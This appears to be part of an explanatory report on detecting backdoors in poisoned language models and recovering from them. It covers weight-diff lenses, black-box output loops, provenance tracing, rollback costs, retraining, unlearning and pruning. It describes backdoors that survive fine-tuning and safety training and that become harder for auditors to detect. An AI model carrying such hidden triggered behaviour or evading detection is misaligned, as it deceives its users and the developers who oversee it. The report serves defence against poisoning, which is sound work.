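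A developer who has the exact base model can examine what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared several ways of translating those changes into words. The best method placed a word that identified the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings, all based on one 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it in the list.

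Every method tested failed on at least one backdoor or evasion. Two apparent detections turned out to be false, because control models trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers showed similar signs. Fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes a model, so a difference from the base model does not by itself show that a backdoor is present.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also report that Watch the Weights, the detector that raised many false alarms on Boisvert and colleagues' agents, did far better in its original tests. In those tests, which included models poisoned through RLHF, it blocked up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-alarm rate under 1%.

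*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes a test for models that are available only through a service, in which each answer is fed back in as the next prompt. The theory is that a poisoned model's answers will drift towards its poisoned training data.

### Recovering with good records

Suppose a developer has updated its model every week since March, and in June it learns that a supplier's March batch contained false labels. The developer should first stop the updates and keep new user ratings out of training, because users have been rating the suspect model's answers. If the model is an agent, the developer may also need to remove its access to tools.

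Next, the developer should preserve the evidence by copying the batch, the affected checkpoints and the access logs to a place that the suspected accounts cannot reach. It should do this before deleting the false records, because they may contain the trigger, which the defender in ToxScreen had to guess.

The developer can then use provenance records to trace the batch forward through every dataset version, reward model and checkpoint that used it. The search must include indirect uses, such as answers that a suspect model wrote and another model later learned from. It must also cover any other data supplied by the same people or accounts. Without provenance records, the developer would have to infer from the weights which data a model had seen, and no test described here can do that reliably.

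Rolling back a model means restoring the last version that the affected data did not influence, which requires a saved copy of that version and a record of what went into it. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o within about a day because it still had a copy. Recreating a lost checkpoint is much harder, since repeating the training run may not produce the same weights.

Storing every version can be expensive. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At one update every five hours, 13 weeks of checkpoints would fill about 61 terabytes. Saving one a week would take less than 2 terabytes, but a rollback could lose up to a week of sound training as well. The developer also needs the matching reward model, filters and grading code, or the next training run may bring the fault back.

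Deleting the false records doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, so the developer has to retrain from the clean checkpoint, starting with the reward model if there is one. Dropping the supplier's whole batch is safer than dropping only the records a detector flags, because a few hundred missed records may be enough to plant the backdoor again.

If the developer has found the trigger, testing the new model is fairly simple. If the backdoor still worked 1% of the time, a test of 300 triggered prompts would miss it only about 5% of the time. The tests should include variations on the trigger, and the developer should also run them on the preserved poisoned model, because a test that the poisoned model passes can't show that its replacement is clean.

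### When there is no clean version

A team that downloaded a poisoned model may have no earlier version to return to, and further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that started clean, so the backdoor could not be detected from task accuracy. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how one round of renewed safety training nearly eliminated some backdoors with short triggers, while some with longer triggers survived several rounds.

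Safety training can also make a backdoor harder to detect. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the earlier Anthropic experiment on persistent backdoors found this effect after training against a model's bad behaviour.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tested a remedy on an 8-billion-parameter agent. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In other cases the original survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the new behaviour.

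The unlearning step removed most of the surviving backdoors. With the better of two training methods, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Models with several backdoors were more resistant to unlearning, and traces of the original trigger remained in one model's internal activity even after its behaviour returned to normal. The researchers could check whether unlearning had worked because they had planted the original backdoors, but a team that doesn't know the trigger cannot make that check.

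Removing parts of the network is a cruder method. Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to one another. Compliance with harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models' MMLU scores also fell by about a quarter. Backdoors that made models negative were harder to remove. Removing 90% of the heads made these backdoors more active, while the models' general ability collapsed.

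A more targeted repair requires knowing which parts of the model to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study backdoors that switched a model's language. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but suppressing such a feature does not necessarily stop the behaviour. Unless a team can identify the trigger and test the repair against it, replacing the model is safer than trying to clean it.
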